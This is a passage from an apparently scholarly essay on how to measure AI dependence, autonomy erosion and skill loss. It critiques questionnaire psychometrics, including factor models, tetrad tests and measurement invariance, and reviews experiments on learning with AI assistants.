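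The cut-off affects which harm contributes most to the score. Reality distortion was the most common of the three at the severe level, but action distortion was the most common when moderate and severe ratings were combined. The cut-off also discards information about severity. A conversation with three severe ratings counts the same as one with a single moderate rating, so D wouldn't change if an assistant made its worst conversations worse.

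More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but a one-level error between mild and moderate can flip D. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level for every conversation except the severe ones. The 95% figure therefore only weakly supports the rates that depend on D. "Any of the three" is still a sensible rule for a monitor meant to catch each kind of risk, as long as nobody reads the rate as the amount of some underlying condition.

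### Questions that give an indicator its role

Once the definition is fixed, the team can sort its indicators using the criteria that Jarvis, MacKenzie and Podsakoff (2003) developed in *A Critical Review of Construct Indicators and Measurement Model Misspecification*. Petter, Straub and Rai (2007) reprint these criteria in *Specifying Formative Constructs in Information Systems Research* and apply them to information systems. Three of the criteria test familiar differences between the models: which way causation runs, whether researchers can drop an indicator without changing what the construct covers, and whether the indicators should correlate. The fourth is whether the indicators should have the same causes and consequences. Reflective indicators should, while formative ones can each have their own.

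Applying the criteria can be difficult even with familiar scales. Petter and colleagues discuss a widely used scale for the perceived usefulness of software, which most researchers treat as reflective. It includes one item on working faster and another on working more effectively, and a program could help with one but not the other. The scale's high alpha doesn't show that it is reflective, because respondents may answer similar questions alike when they appear in a block. A questionnaire on dependence could have the same problem if it mixed "AI saves me time" with "I work badly without AI".

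*Confusing Reflective & Formative Scales* (Jarvis et al., 2003) argues that no construct is formative or reflective in itself, using job satisfaction as an example. If job satisfaction means an overall positive attitude, "I like my job" is a reflective item. If it means a combination of attitudes to things such as pay, hours and colleagues, each attitude needs its own formative item. Researchers should decide which meaning they intend before collecting data.

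These criteria leave out risk factors, which Bollen and Bauldry call covariates. Their example uses survey data on the perceived health of 483 Americans. A person who comes to feel healthier will probably rate their health higher, so the self-rating is an effect. A hospital stay can make someone feel less healthy, but feeling less healthy won't necessarily put them in hospital, so the stay is a cause. Age may also affect perceived health, but it isn't part of what "perceived health" means, so it is a covariate. Hospital stays and age enter the equation for the latent variable in the same way. Only the definition of perceived health separates them, and Bollen and Bauldry admit that the distinction isn't always clear.

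A team can combine these tests into three questions. First, would the indicator change if the construct changed? If so, it is an effect. Second, if it isn't an effect, would dropping it leave part of the definition out of the score? If not, it is at most a risk factor. Third, could the construct change while all the remaining indicators stayed the same? If so, they are causes; otherwise, they are components. Kruasom also recognises proxies, which stand in for something the researcher hasn't measured. For example, hours of use often serve as a proxy for how much someone delegates.

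Researchers can identify an indicator's role correctly and still put it in the wrong model. Kruasom has researchers check five things in order: what kind of thing the construct is, what role each indicator has, whether the equations match, what evidence would count against them, and how far the result applies. Failures at one or more of these stages produce seven types of misalignment, which the table illustrates with examples from autonomy erosion.

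| Type of misalignment | Example in a metric of autonomy erosion |
|---|---|
| Ontological–structural | The team defines erosion as a total of separate losses, then models it as one common cause of them. |
| Indicator–construct | It drops the unaided test as a duplicate of the questionnaire, though the definition includes skill. |
| Epistemological–statistical | It concludes that dependence is a single trait because a one-factor model fits. |
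| Conceptual–identification | It models erosion as the result of delegation and attachment but measures none of its effects. |
| Error–specification | It treats logged delegation as exact, though people also use AI on other devices. |
| Level-of-abstraction | It measures distress and lost skill but never decides whether general dependence causes them or consists of them. |
| Context–interpretation | It applies a scale developed with students to office workers without checking that the answers mean the same. |

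Kruasom doesn't claim that different researchers would reach the same diagnosis with this framework. For now, the framework is more useful as a list of mistakes to look for than as a procedure for choosing a model.

### Sorting eleven indicators

The table sorts Sharma and colleagues' seven ratings and four other indicators under two definitions of erosion. The second column uses Sharma and colleagues' definition, a bad outcome of a conversation for the user, and "component" there means part of their count. The third column uses a person's loss of the ability to believe, judge and act for themselves.

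| Indicator | Erosion as an outcome | Erosion as a lost capacity | Reason to sort it differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | Component | Risk factor | Cause, if accepting false claims weakens judgement |
| Value judgement distortion potential | Component | Cause | Effect, if the user already distrusts their own judgement |
| Action distortion potential | Component | Cause | Risk factor, if the user only wants to save time |
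| Authority projection (treating the AI as a superior) | Risk factor | Risk factor | Effect, if lost confidence leads the user to submit |
| Attachment | Risk factor | Risk factor | Component, if autonomy includes emotional independence |
| Reliance and dependency | Risk factor | Effect | The construct itself, in dependence questionnaires |
| Vulnerability | Risk factor | Risk factor | Effect, if losing the ability to cope alone brings on the crisis |
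| Hours of use | Risk factor | Risk factor | Proxy for delegation, if there are no detailed logs |
| Unedited drafts | Component, if the message expresses the user's values | Cause | Effect, if the user can no longer revise them |
| Unaided test scores | Risk factor, if the user needs the skill to perceive, judge or act well | Effect | Component, if the definition lists particular skills |
| Expressed regret | Effect | Unusable, since regret requires intact judgement | Effect, if the loss is recent and the user notices it |

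The most consequential disagreement is over reliance. Sharma and colleagues call it an amplifying factor, along with authority projection, attachment and vulnerability, and say that these factors do not directly indicate disempowerment. Their severe level of reliance, at which a user can't function without AI, is close to what questionnaires such as AIDep-22 set out to measure. Both positions are reasonable. A person who relies on an assistant may still hold true beliefs and act on their own values, but the researchers also say that reliance can indicate "an eroded capacity for independent decision-making". If autonomy is defined as a capacity, reliance of that kind is an effect of its erosion.

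The data don't show whether reliance is a cause, a part or an effect of disempowerment. Disempowerment potential and signs of actual disempowerment both became more common as reliance grew more severe, but this would happen in all three cases. Some of the association may also arise because the same model made all the ratings from the same transcript, and because requests like "tell me what to do" appear in the descriptions of value judgement distortion, authority projection and reliance.

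How a buyer should compare two assistants depends on whether the assistants made their users reliant. Suppose 10% of conversations with assistant A come from reliant users, against 2% with assistant B. For both assistants, the counting rule flags 10% of reliant users' conversations and 1% of everyone else's, so it flags 1.9% of all conversations with A and 1.2% with B. Adjusting for reliance makes the two assistants come out equal, which is fair if A's users were already reliant when they arrived but hides the harm if A made them reliant.

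The choice of definition also affects how well an intervention appears to work. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) compared the lessons of an AI teaching framework with the seven ratings. The lessons matched the three potentials most strongly and had fewer matches with authority projection, attachment and reliance. A course like this seems well aimed if the construct includes only the three potentials, but it leaves out much of the problem if reliance is also included.

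Vulnerability is easier to classify, as a covariate rather than a component. Sharma and colleagues clustered 31,222 conversations with moderate or severe vulnerability, more than for the three potentials combined. If a team counted vulnerability as a component, more than half of the conversations it flagged would involve a vulnerable user, however much the groups overlapped. The score would then mostly reflect who turns to the assistant in a crisis. The team should still measure vulnerability, since Bollen and Bauldry warn that leaving out a covariate can bias the other estimates. If the team left it out, an assistant popular with people in distress could look worse than one used mainly by programmers.

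Sending unedited AI drafts may be both an effect and a cause of autonomy erosion. A user may send them because she has lost confidence in her own writing, and lose more practice by sending them. Jarvis says contradictory answers to the sorting questions usually come from a poor definition, but a better definition wouldn't help here, because the influence runs both ways. The team could learn more by recording drafts one month and testing unaided writing the next, then reversing the order. It should also separate messages by content, since an unedited reply to a delivery company has little to do with anyone's values.

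People will also disagree about which skills belong in an unaided test. By the reasoning of the GPS example, an adult who always has a calculator loses nothing by forgetting fractions. A teacher might object that someone who can't do fractions won't notice when the calculator's answer is absurd. That objection fits Sharma and colleagues' exception for skills that people need in order to perceive accurately. Part of the disagreement is therefore factual, and a team could test it by giving users AI answers with planted errors and checking whether those who have lost a skill miss more of them. Under an outcome definition, the team would keep only the skills that make a difference, while under a capacity definition it could also include skills that people value for their own sake.

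## Testing a single-trait model of AI dependence questionnaires

Questionnaires on AI dependence usually produce a total score, which measures one trait only if a single underlying condition causes the answers. Their developers use factor analysis, a family of methods that explain the correlations among many items by a few latent variables, to argue that one does. But these methods assume from the start a reflective model, in which latent variables cause the answers, so a good result is weaker evidence for a single trait than it seems.

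### How researchers build a dependence scale

Wu and colleagues developed AIDep-22 in the usual way. They wrote 26 statements, adapting many from scales of smartphone addiction and questionnaires on how useful people find a technology. After five experts rated the statements, the researchers deleted four as redundant. One of these was "I tend to delegate tasks that require deep thinking to AI", which they thought was too similar to a statement about becoming mentally lazy. Deleting it loses little under a reflective model, but a busy student may delegate hard thinking without having become lazy.

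Next, 400 students answered the remaining 22 items, and an exploratory analysis grouped items that correlated with each other. To stay in the scale, an item needed a loading of at least 0.50 on one factor and no loading above 0.35 on any other. All 22 items met this rule. An item measuring a separate cause of dependence might not have met it, because such an item need not correlate with the others. Wu and colleagues used principal component analysis for this step. That method has no latent variables, so the step didn't test a reflective model.

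In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers decide in advance which items belong to which factor, then check how closely the model reproduces the observed correlations. The chi-square statistic (χ²) measures the discrepancy, and researchers judge it against the model's degrees of freedom, the number of ways the data could have contradicted the model. They also report the CFI, which is 1 for a perfect fit and by convention should be at least 0.90, and the RMSEA, which should be below about 0.08. The AIDep-22 model fit very well by all these measures in a second sample of 400 students. Developers then also report alpha.

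*Generative artificial intelligence dependency* (Goh, 2025) developed a shorter scale, the Generative AI Dependency Scale, in six studies with participants from the United States and Singapore. Its 11 items cover cognitive preoccupation, negative consequences and withdrawal. *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale* (Alkan, Boduroğlu and Yıgıter, 2026), which translated the scale into Turkish, reports that the original pool had 30 items. The final scale leaves out the mood regulation dimension because it overlapped with negative consequences. Wu and colleagues made emotional dependence one of their four dimensions, so the two scales differ in what they measure despite having nearly the same name.

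In *Generative AI dependency and perceived learning outcomes among university students*, Li, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave Chinese students Goh's scale along with questions on effort and learning. In *The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency*, Zhu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) instead adapted the Internet Addiction Test and kept 15 items in two factors, which they named "Cognitive Integration and Habit" and "Autonomy Erosion and Life Proxy".

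| Study | Respondents | Dependence items and factors | Reported fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Two samples of 400 students at one Chinese university | 22 items, 4 factors | CFI 0.994, RMSEA 0.018 |
| Alkan and colleagues | 640 people in Turkey | 11 items, 3 factors | CFI 0.996, RMSEA 0.053 |
| Li and colleagues | 982 students at three Chinese institutions | 11 items, 3 factors | CFI 0.953, RMSEA 0.043 (with 13 other items) |
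| Zhu and colleagues | 576 students | 15 items, 2 factors | CFI 0.89, RMSEA 0.06 (with 22 other items) |

Zhu and colleagues found and confirmed their two factors in the same sample. They later re-estimated the model on a random half of that sample and got similar results, but they had already used those students' answers to find the factors.

### Items that may be causes or consequences

The AIDep-22 item "I would feel anxious and frustrated if I couldn't use AI for my studies" describes a plausible effect of dependence. A student who becomes more dependent should agree with it more strongly. "I delegate almost all my academic tasks to AI" more plausibly describes a cause of dependence, because students who delegate their work get less practice. The full item adds that AI does the tasks faster and better, so it also measures the student's opinion of AI.

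One item in the "Autonomy Erosion" factor is "People around me have commented that I can't work/think without AI". Such comments would be an indirect consequence of dependence, and they would also be affected by how much friends notice and how willing they are to mention it. Someone who works alone could lose a great deal of autonomy without hearing any such comments.

Two of the studies give perceived loss of ability opposite causal roles. AIDep-22 treats the item "After using AI, my ability to independently analyze and solve problems has declined" as an effect of cognitive dependence, with a loading of 0.775. Zhu and colleagues use a nearly identical statement to measure "erosion of self-efficacy", which they model as a cause of dependence. They report a standardised path from erosion to dependence of 0.48 in one model and 0.44 in another. If perceived loss of ability is part of dependence,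 as AIDep-22 assumes, these paths partly relate dependence to itself. Both studies questioned each student only once, so neither can show whether the perceived loss or the dependence came first.

### One general dependence or several

To justify a total score, researchers often fit a second-order model, in which general dependence causes the dimensions and the dimensions cause the answers. Whether they can test this model with their data depends on the number of dimensions.

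Zhu and colleagues' two factors have only one correlation between them, but a second-order model has to estimate two loadings from it. If the correlation were 0.6, loadings of 0.75 and 0.8 would reproduce it, and so would loadings of 0.6 and 1. Both pairs fit equally well, so the correlation between the factors can't test the overall dependence score that the researchers use.

A second-order model of three dimensions has three loadings with which to fit three correlations. In Li and colleagues' data, preoccupation correlates at about 0.68 with negative consequences and 0.63 with withdrawal, and negative consequences and withdrawal correlate at 0.55. Second-order loadings of 0.88 for preoccupation, 0.77 for negative consequences and 0.71 for withdrawal reproduce all three correlations to within rounding. Suitable loadings exist for any three positive correlations unless one is so low relative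 to the other two that a loading would have to exceed 1. When suitable loadings exist, the second-order model fits exactly as well as a model with three correlated factors, so its good fit is no evidence of general dependence.

Alkan and colleagues nevertheless cite the fit of their second-order model as support for adding up all 11 items. Both models have 41 degrees of freedom, as expected, but the reported χ² is 112.4 for the correlated factors and 120.1 for the second-order model. Equivalent models should have the same χ². The difference probably comes from the estimation, perhaps from an extra constraint or a value that the software held at its limit, and it is not evidence for or against the existence of general dependence.

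Adding other variables makes the second-order model testable, because general dependence must then account for all the relations between its dimensions and those variables. When Li and colleagues replaced their seven correlated factors with a second-order model, χ² rose by 30.6 for 12 degrees of freedom. A rise at least that large would occur in about two of every thousand samples if the second-order model were correct. The CFI fell by only 0.002, and they kept the second-order model on theoretical grounds. That model also imposed a general factor on perceived learning, which may have caused some or all of the misfit.

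AIDep-22 has four dimensions, which is enough to test a single-trait model without adding other variables. Wu and colleagues describe a second-order model but report 203 degrees of freedom. The 22 items have 253 variances and covariances. A model with four correlated factors estimates 50 parameters, leaving 203 degrees of freedom, while a second-order model estimates 48, leaving 205. The excellent fit they report therefore seems to be for the model with four correlated factors, which doesn't include general dependence.

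### Vanishing tetrads

A tetrad is the difference between two products of correlations among four variables. *Model Evaluation in Generalized Structured Component Analysis Using Confirmatory Tetrad Analysis* credits Glymour and colleagues with using tetrads to search for models, and Bollen and Ting with developing a tetrad test for models chosen in advance.

Suppose one factor causes four items with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the items have nothing else in common. The six correlations, each the product of two loadings, form three pairs that each cover all four items:

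- r₁₂ × r₃₄ = 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- r₁₃ × r₂₄ = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- r₁₄ × r₂₃ = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

The products are equal because each contains all four loadings, so every tetrad is zero, or "vanishes". If r₁₂ were 0.70 instead of 0.56, the first product would be 0.21 and the products would no longer all be equal. The extra correlation might mean that one item affects the other, or only that they share a phrase, so a failed test doesn't prove that the items are formative. A passed test doesn't prove a common cause either, since a network with equal correlations would also pass.

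The test is more informative when researchers compare specific alternatives. *Exploring the causal and effect nature of EQ-5D dimensions* applies the test to a five-item health questionnaire. If all five items are effects of health, 15 tetrads should vanish, three for each set of four items. If the three items on activity and participation are effects and the other two are causes, nine of the 15 should vanish. A set with two effects and two causes has one vanishing tetrad, which amounts to the proportionality constraint in a MIMIC model. For AI dependence, a researcher could compare a model in which all five items are effects with one in which two of them, delegation and seeking reassurance, are causes. If the nine shared tetrads vanished and the other six didn't, the mixed model would be the better choice.

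The published correlations among AIDep-22's four dimensions give products of 0.055, 0.060 and 0.055. These are consistent with one general factor, but the test is weak because, with 400 students, chance alone could move the differences between them by about 0.02. This general dependence factor would have loadings of about 0.5, so it would explain only about a quarter of the variance in each dimension. Together with the item loadings, these figures imply that it would explain about half of the variance in total scores. Most of the rest would come from variation specific to each dimension, such as differences in students' emotional reliance on AI that general dependence doesn't explain.

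### Yes-saying and self-report

Even this weak general factor may not be dependence. Kruasom lists shared wording and a common method among the reasons items correlate, and yes-saying, some people's tendency to agree with statements of any kind, will produce such correlations. AIDep-22's loadings imply that items from different dimensions correlate at about 0.14. If yes-saying accounted for 14% of the variance in the answers to each item, it could produce these correlations on its own. It would also give 22 otherwise unrelated items an alpha of 0.78.

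Wu and colleagues tried to limit yes-saying by mixing statements about distress with pleasant ones about feeling supported. But agreeing with either kind raises the dependence score, so students who agree with everything still score high. Goh's scale has no reversed items either. Developers could add statements that dependent students should disagree with, such as "I can finish an assignment comfortably without AI".

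The pattern of correlations also seems to change between samples. Alqahtani (2026), in *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students*, adapted nine AIDep-22 items for 227 students in Riyadh. The nine items had an alpha of 0.94, which implies an average correlation between items of about 0.62, compared with 0.23 in the full scale. Higher dependence went with higher academic self-efficacy (standardised coefficient 0.25, adjusted for other variables), whereas Wu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.46. Under a reflective model, shortening a scale shouldn't reverse its relation to another variable. The short version may not measure the same thing as the original, though the reversal could also come from differences between the studies in country, language and measure of self-efficacy.

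Factor analysis also can't show whether scores are too high overall, because adding a point to everyone's answers would leave the correlations unchanged. The average AIDep-22 score was 3.94, and the researchers class 3.50 or above as high dependence. Yet 74% of their students used AI one to four times a week, and another 11% used it rarely or never. In Li and colleagues' sample, 66% used AI for learning almost every day, but the sample's average on Goh's scale was 2.99. The scales have different items, so these averages aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that AIDep-22's threshold for high dependence is too low.

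Comparing questionnaire answers with chat logs would help separate reliance on AI from willingness to admit it. *Measuring undergraduate students' reliance on generative AI during problem-solving* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire on when and how students rely on AI. According to NTU's summary, the researchers compared the answers of high-scoring groups with these students' chat histories. This can identify students who exaggerate their reliance, but finding heavy users who understate it would also require the logs of low scorers. Even complete logs would only check the items on behaviour, since a student may use AI constantly and feel no distress without it.

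### Testing the factor against other variables

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2022), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, test whether items relate to the rest of the world only through the factor. If they do, any other variable Z must be related to each item in proportion to the item's loading λ. For a Z with two values, such as treatment and control, this means that for any two items i and j

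[E(Xᵢ | Z = 1) − E(Xᵢ | Z = 0)] / λᵢ = [E(Xⱼ | Z = 1) − E(Xⱼ | Z = 0)] / λⱼ

where E(Xᵢ | Z = 1) is the average answer to item i in the treatment group. Suppose a redesigned chatbot reduces dependence, and the answers to an item with a loading of 0.8 fall by 0.4 standard deviations. Answers to an item with a loading of 0.5 should then fall by 0.25. If they don't change at all, the redesign didn't work through a single factor alone. The same rule holds for outcomes and for variables that are only associated with the factor, and researchers don't need to control for confounders.

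The Satisfaction with Life Scale has five items and a long record of good psychometric results. Among 12,998 Americans, higher scores on four of the items were each associated with a 15–28% lower risk of dying over the next four years. For the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", the difference was 2%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test rejected the model with a single causal factor, with a p-value of about one in a hundred billion. They still consider the scale a useful summary of how satisfied people are with their lives.

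Wu and colleagues' published results can be used for a rough version of this test, with the four dimension scores as the items and students' sex as Z. The second-order loadings are similar, so if sex were related to the dimensions only through general dependence, the gap between men and women should be similar on all four. In the combined sample of 800, men scored 0.44 standard deviations higher on emotional dependence and 0.28 higher on cognitive dependence, but there was almost no difference in functional dependence or loss of control. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps this uneven. Men and women may interpret some items differently, but comparing their totals would be misleading in that case too. Wu and colleagues report that men are more dependent overall (4.01 against 3.91), but their data show a difference in only two dimensions.

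Self-efficacy comes closer to what a general factor predicts, since its correlations with the four dimensions are similar, ranging from −0.28 to −0.32. Self-reported extent of AI use does not, because it correlates at 0.34 with functional dependence but only 0.14 with loss of control. Some of this difference arises because several functional dependence items describe using AI. Overall, the evidence counts against using the total score to explain how much students use AI or how men and women differ, but each dimension could still be a separate latent variable.

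### Measurement invariance

A scale is invariant if it works the same way in different groups. Researchers check in stages that the same items belong to the same factors in each group, that the loadings are equal, that people with the same level of the trait give the same average answers, and that the error variances are equal. A scale that passes every stage has strict invariance. Without testing invariance, researchers can't rule out that a gap in scores between groups might reflect how people understand the questions.

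Alkan and colleagues report strict invariance across eight groupings, including sex, age and education. They also compared 592 AI users with 48 people who didn't use AI, and the scale worked equally well in both groups. This is odd, because questions about withdrawal should mean little to people who don't use AI. Perhaps 48 people were too few to reveal a difference. Otherwise, the items may measure something that doesn't require using AI, such as a general attitude to it or a habit of agreeing with questionnaire statements.

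Invariance also doesn't show that the model is right in either group. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, points out that a model may misrepresent the same causes in both groups, and that a one-factor model can perfectly fit data that three factors produced. Hayduk re-examined a three-factor model of job quality in Britain and the United States, which other researchers had used to demonstrate invariance testing. The model already fitted badly, with a χ² of 448 on 102 degrees of freedom. When Hayduk added sex and age as causes of the three factors, χ² rose to 680 on 138, mainly because the factors couldn't explain how sex and age related to the individual items. A developer of a dependence scale could make the same check, since most surveys already record sex and age.

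### The case for a shared cause

The reflective model is most plausible for a narrower set of symptoms, namely preoccupation, withdrawal and loss of control. Addiction researchers treat these as components of one disorder, and a common process could produce all three in AI users. If quick, effortless help rewards each use, the urge to use AI may grow, making users think about it more often, feel uncomfortable without it and find it hard to cut down. Negative consequences and lost skill would then be results of the condition, and delegation would be one of the habits that strengthen it.

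Some results for Goh's scale support this account. Preoccupation and withdrawal correlate at about 0.63 in Li and colleagues' sample, and Goh found that scores were stable when people retook the test (a reliability of 0.85). On AIDep-22, however, emotional dependence and loss of control correlate at only 0.22. The emotional items include finding conversations with AI pleasant and supportive, which a satisfied user with no compulsion could endorse. Giving both scales to the same people would show whether the difference comes from the items or the samples.

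The single-trait model also predicts that a user's symptoms will rise and fall together, which a single survey can't show. Researchers could question the same users every week and include a planned period without AI. If discomfort, preoccupation and failed attempts to cut down changed in proportion to their loadings, adding the three together would be a defensible way to measure compulsive use. If discomfort rose first and the others followed, a network model would be more likely. Until such data exist, researchers using AIDep-22 should report its four scores separately.

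## Measuring offloading and the loss of unaided skill

Researchers measure offloading, and the loss of skill that may follow, in four ways. They ask people how much they offload, log how much of the work the AI does, count how often people accept wrong advice, and test people without the AI after they have used it for a while. Some of the things measured probably cause others, so it would not make sense to add up the four results as if each captured a separate loss.

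### Self-reports and logs

People's reports of how much they rely on AI match their behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People do seem to remember whether they used AI at all. Of the 37 participants who told Liu and colleagues they hadn't used the assistant, 84% had sent it no messages.

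People are worse at recalling what they used AI for. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, compared students' accounts with their ChatGPT logs. The students reported less drafting and editing than the logs showed, perhaps out of embarrassment. But they also under-reported asking for explanations (46% against 57% in the logs), which isn't embarrassing, so some of them may have forgotten. People can also misjudge their effort. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI assistance raised programmers' measured workload as they read code, but their own sense of the workload didn't match the measurements. A later quiz without AI also took them more effort.

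Logs avoid these problems, but researchers must still decide what counts as delegating. *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 coding sessions, found that developers often reported a fault in a few words, such as "still not working", and left the diagnosis to the assistant. But developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) rated finding and fixing bugs as practically unchanged by AI, even though they stepped through code with a debugger much less. Both findings could be accurate if developers count bugs the assistant located as ones they found themselves. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, recommends recording who does the planning, generating, monitoring, checking and correcting, because a single figure for the share of work delegated hides such differences.

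### Wrong advice and the two reliance ratios

Someone who follows correct advice has used a tool well, so a plain count of accepted advice says little about autonomy. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced a measure that takes the quality of the advice into account. They define appropriate reliance as telling good advice from bad and acting on the difference. The participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final one. Two ratios summarise the cases in which exactly one of them was right at first:

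- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong and the AI right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person holds firm, out of those where the person was right and the AI wrong.

Suppose someone works through 60 such cases.

| | Cases | Follows the AI | Holds firm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
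| Person wrong, AI right | 40 | 30 | 10 | AI reliance 30/40 = 0.75 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 20 | 12 | 8 | Self-reliance 8/20 = 0.40 |

This person followed the AI in 42 of the 60 cases, or 70%, and got 38 right, two fewer than if they had always followed it. A second person could also follow it 42 times, in all 40 cases where it was right and only two where it was wrong. That person would get 58 right and have ratios of 1.00 and 0.90. Both people follow the advice at the same raw rate, so that rate can't show the first person's habit of giving up correct answers.

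The two ratios can move in opposite directions. Someone who always follows the AI has an AI reliance of 1 and a self-reliance of 0, and someone who never follows it has the reverse. Anything that makes people more willing to switch to the AI's answer tends to raise AI reliance and lower self-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports this pattern for explanations that included examples. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the format of the advice, but participants overrode wrong advice less often (37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% without explanations). Self-reliance is the relevant ratio for a measure of autonomy erosion, because a person with low AI reliance may be stubborn and may make more mistakes but hasn't lost any independence.

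Self-reliance can also miss a loss of skill, because it counts only the cases the person got right at first. Suppose the first person's skill declines, and ten of those 20 answers are now wrong from the start. The AI is wrong in these cases too, so they drop out of both ratios. If the person keeps four of the remaining ten right answers, self-reliance would still be 0.40, although they used to keep eight. People who ask the AI before thinking have no first answer to compare. Researchers can require one, but that makes the people who offload most do the thinking they normally skip.

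*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also assumes that people have a prediction of their own. It compares their results with the best that anyone could achieve by combining that prediction with the AI's recommendation. Both methods need a correct answer, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may not have one. The ratios therefore can't cover the conversations about values that Sharma and colleagues rated.

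### From delegation to weaker skill and back

A programmer who hands her debugging to an assistant gets less practice at it. Her skill then weakens, or never develops, and she has more reason to hand over the next bug. Liu and colleagues suggest that offloading could also reinforce itself because working without AI feels slow once people have seen it finish a task in seconds. Accepting wrong advice probably comes late in this chain, since people who can't spot an error are more likely to accept it.

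Correlations alone can't distinguish this chain from parallel signs of one trait, as with the network of offloading, lost skill and anxiety discussed earlier. Suppose delegation correlates at 0.6 with lost practice, lost practice correlates at 0.5 with weak skill, and delegation affects skill only by reducing practice. Delegation and weak skill will then correlate at 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5). A one-factor model fits these three correlations perfectly, with loadings of 0.6 for delegation, 1 for lost practice and 0.5 for weak skill. The loading of 1 means that the supposed trait is the same variable as lost practice.

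Adding a cause to its effect counts one process twice. For example, an index that adds units of delegated work to units of lost skill counts delegation both directly and through the skill loss it causes. Suppose Ana delegates two units of work and loses one unit of skill, so she scores 3. Ben delegates half a unit, but it is the part of the job he learned most from, so he also loses one unit of skill and scores 1.5. Chloe delegates two units of routine work, loses no skill and scores 2. As a measure of lost ability, the index is wrong for all three, because Ana scores twice as high as Ben for the same loss and Chloe scores higher than Ben despite losing no skill.

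### Experiments on learning with AI

To test the chain, researchers need to measure each link separately. Fan distinguishes the tool an experiment assigns, the work people hand over to it, the output they produce with it, and the change in what they can do without it.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students received one of two GPT-4 tutors or no AI. An ordinary chat interface raised grades on practice problems by 48%, but when students lost access to it, their grades were 17% lower than those of students who had been given no AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the later harm. These results are hard to reconcile with a single trait that grows whenever people use AI, and they fit the idea that skill depends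 on whether the person or the AI does the work. They don't prove that idea, because the researchers assigned the tutors but let students decide how much to delegate. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, students who had used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recorded more of what happened in between. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar Python library. Half had an AI assistant, which didn't make them significantly faster. On a later quiz taken without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, with the widest gap on debugging questions. Screen recordings showed that the group without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. In the proposed chain, delegation removes this practice.

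The recordings also show why the share of delegated work is a poor measure. Four programmers who had the AI write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz, while four who mainly had it troubleshoot and check their work averaged 24%. Two others let the AI write the code and then asked it questions about the code until they understood it. They did well, though a log of AI-written code would have grouped them with the first four. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the AI.

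Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies also showed that some people use AI on tests meant to be taken without it. In the first pilot, 35% of the no-AI group used AI, and in the second about 25% did, despite explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to another platform, where they could check screen recordings. A developer who tests users at home should expect some of the answers to come from AI.

Liu and colleagues repeated their fraction experiment using reading comprehension questions, with 168 participants. Participants answered five questions with or without AI, then three alone. On those three, the AI group got 76% right and skipped 8%, while the control group got 89% right and skipped 1%.

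In the second fraction experiment, participants who mostly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. Delegation may not explain the difference between these two groups of AI users. Participants who had the AI and chose not to use it solved 89%, well above the control group, which also worked without AI. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the pretest didn't show it, and the same could be true of those who asked for hints.

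Contractor and Reyes found the opposite effect of AI access. They had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it, with or without AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the control group averaged 56.3% and the AI group scored 6.7 points higher. A week later, the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead. Students with AI had spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, so delegating one activity had given them more practice at another. The AI group also cheated more on the first test, which Contractor and Reyes estimate could explain up to a third of the immediate gain. The session also gave students a fixed amount of time, whereas in ordinary coursework they might use AI to finish early and learn less.

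Across 13 randomised experiments, Contractor and Reyes found an average gain from AI of 0.18 standard deviations. Many of those experiments used AI as a coach, so the average is weak evidence about people who use it to get answers. The individual results are also fairly weak evidence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a threshold of p = 0.005 for new causal claims. The p-values for Shen and Tamkin's quiz result (0.010), Liu and colleagues' reading result (0.007) and Contractor and Reyes's immediate gain (0.034) are all above it. Liu and colleagues' first fraction experiment meets the threshold, but it is the one with the screening problem.

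Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that practice and skill fall together. Fan describes a study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems AI could solve for them. They did worse on supervised tests and better on unsupervised ones. This is what the chain predicts, but the data are observational, and much else changed for students in those years.

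### Colonoscopy before, during and after AI

Most of these experiments concern skills that people were still acquiring. None of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study had used the library before, so they had no skill in it to lose. Doctors who have performed thousands of colonoscopies have an established skill that could decline, and hospitals already record how often these doctors find growths in the bowel.

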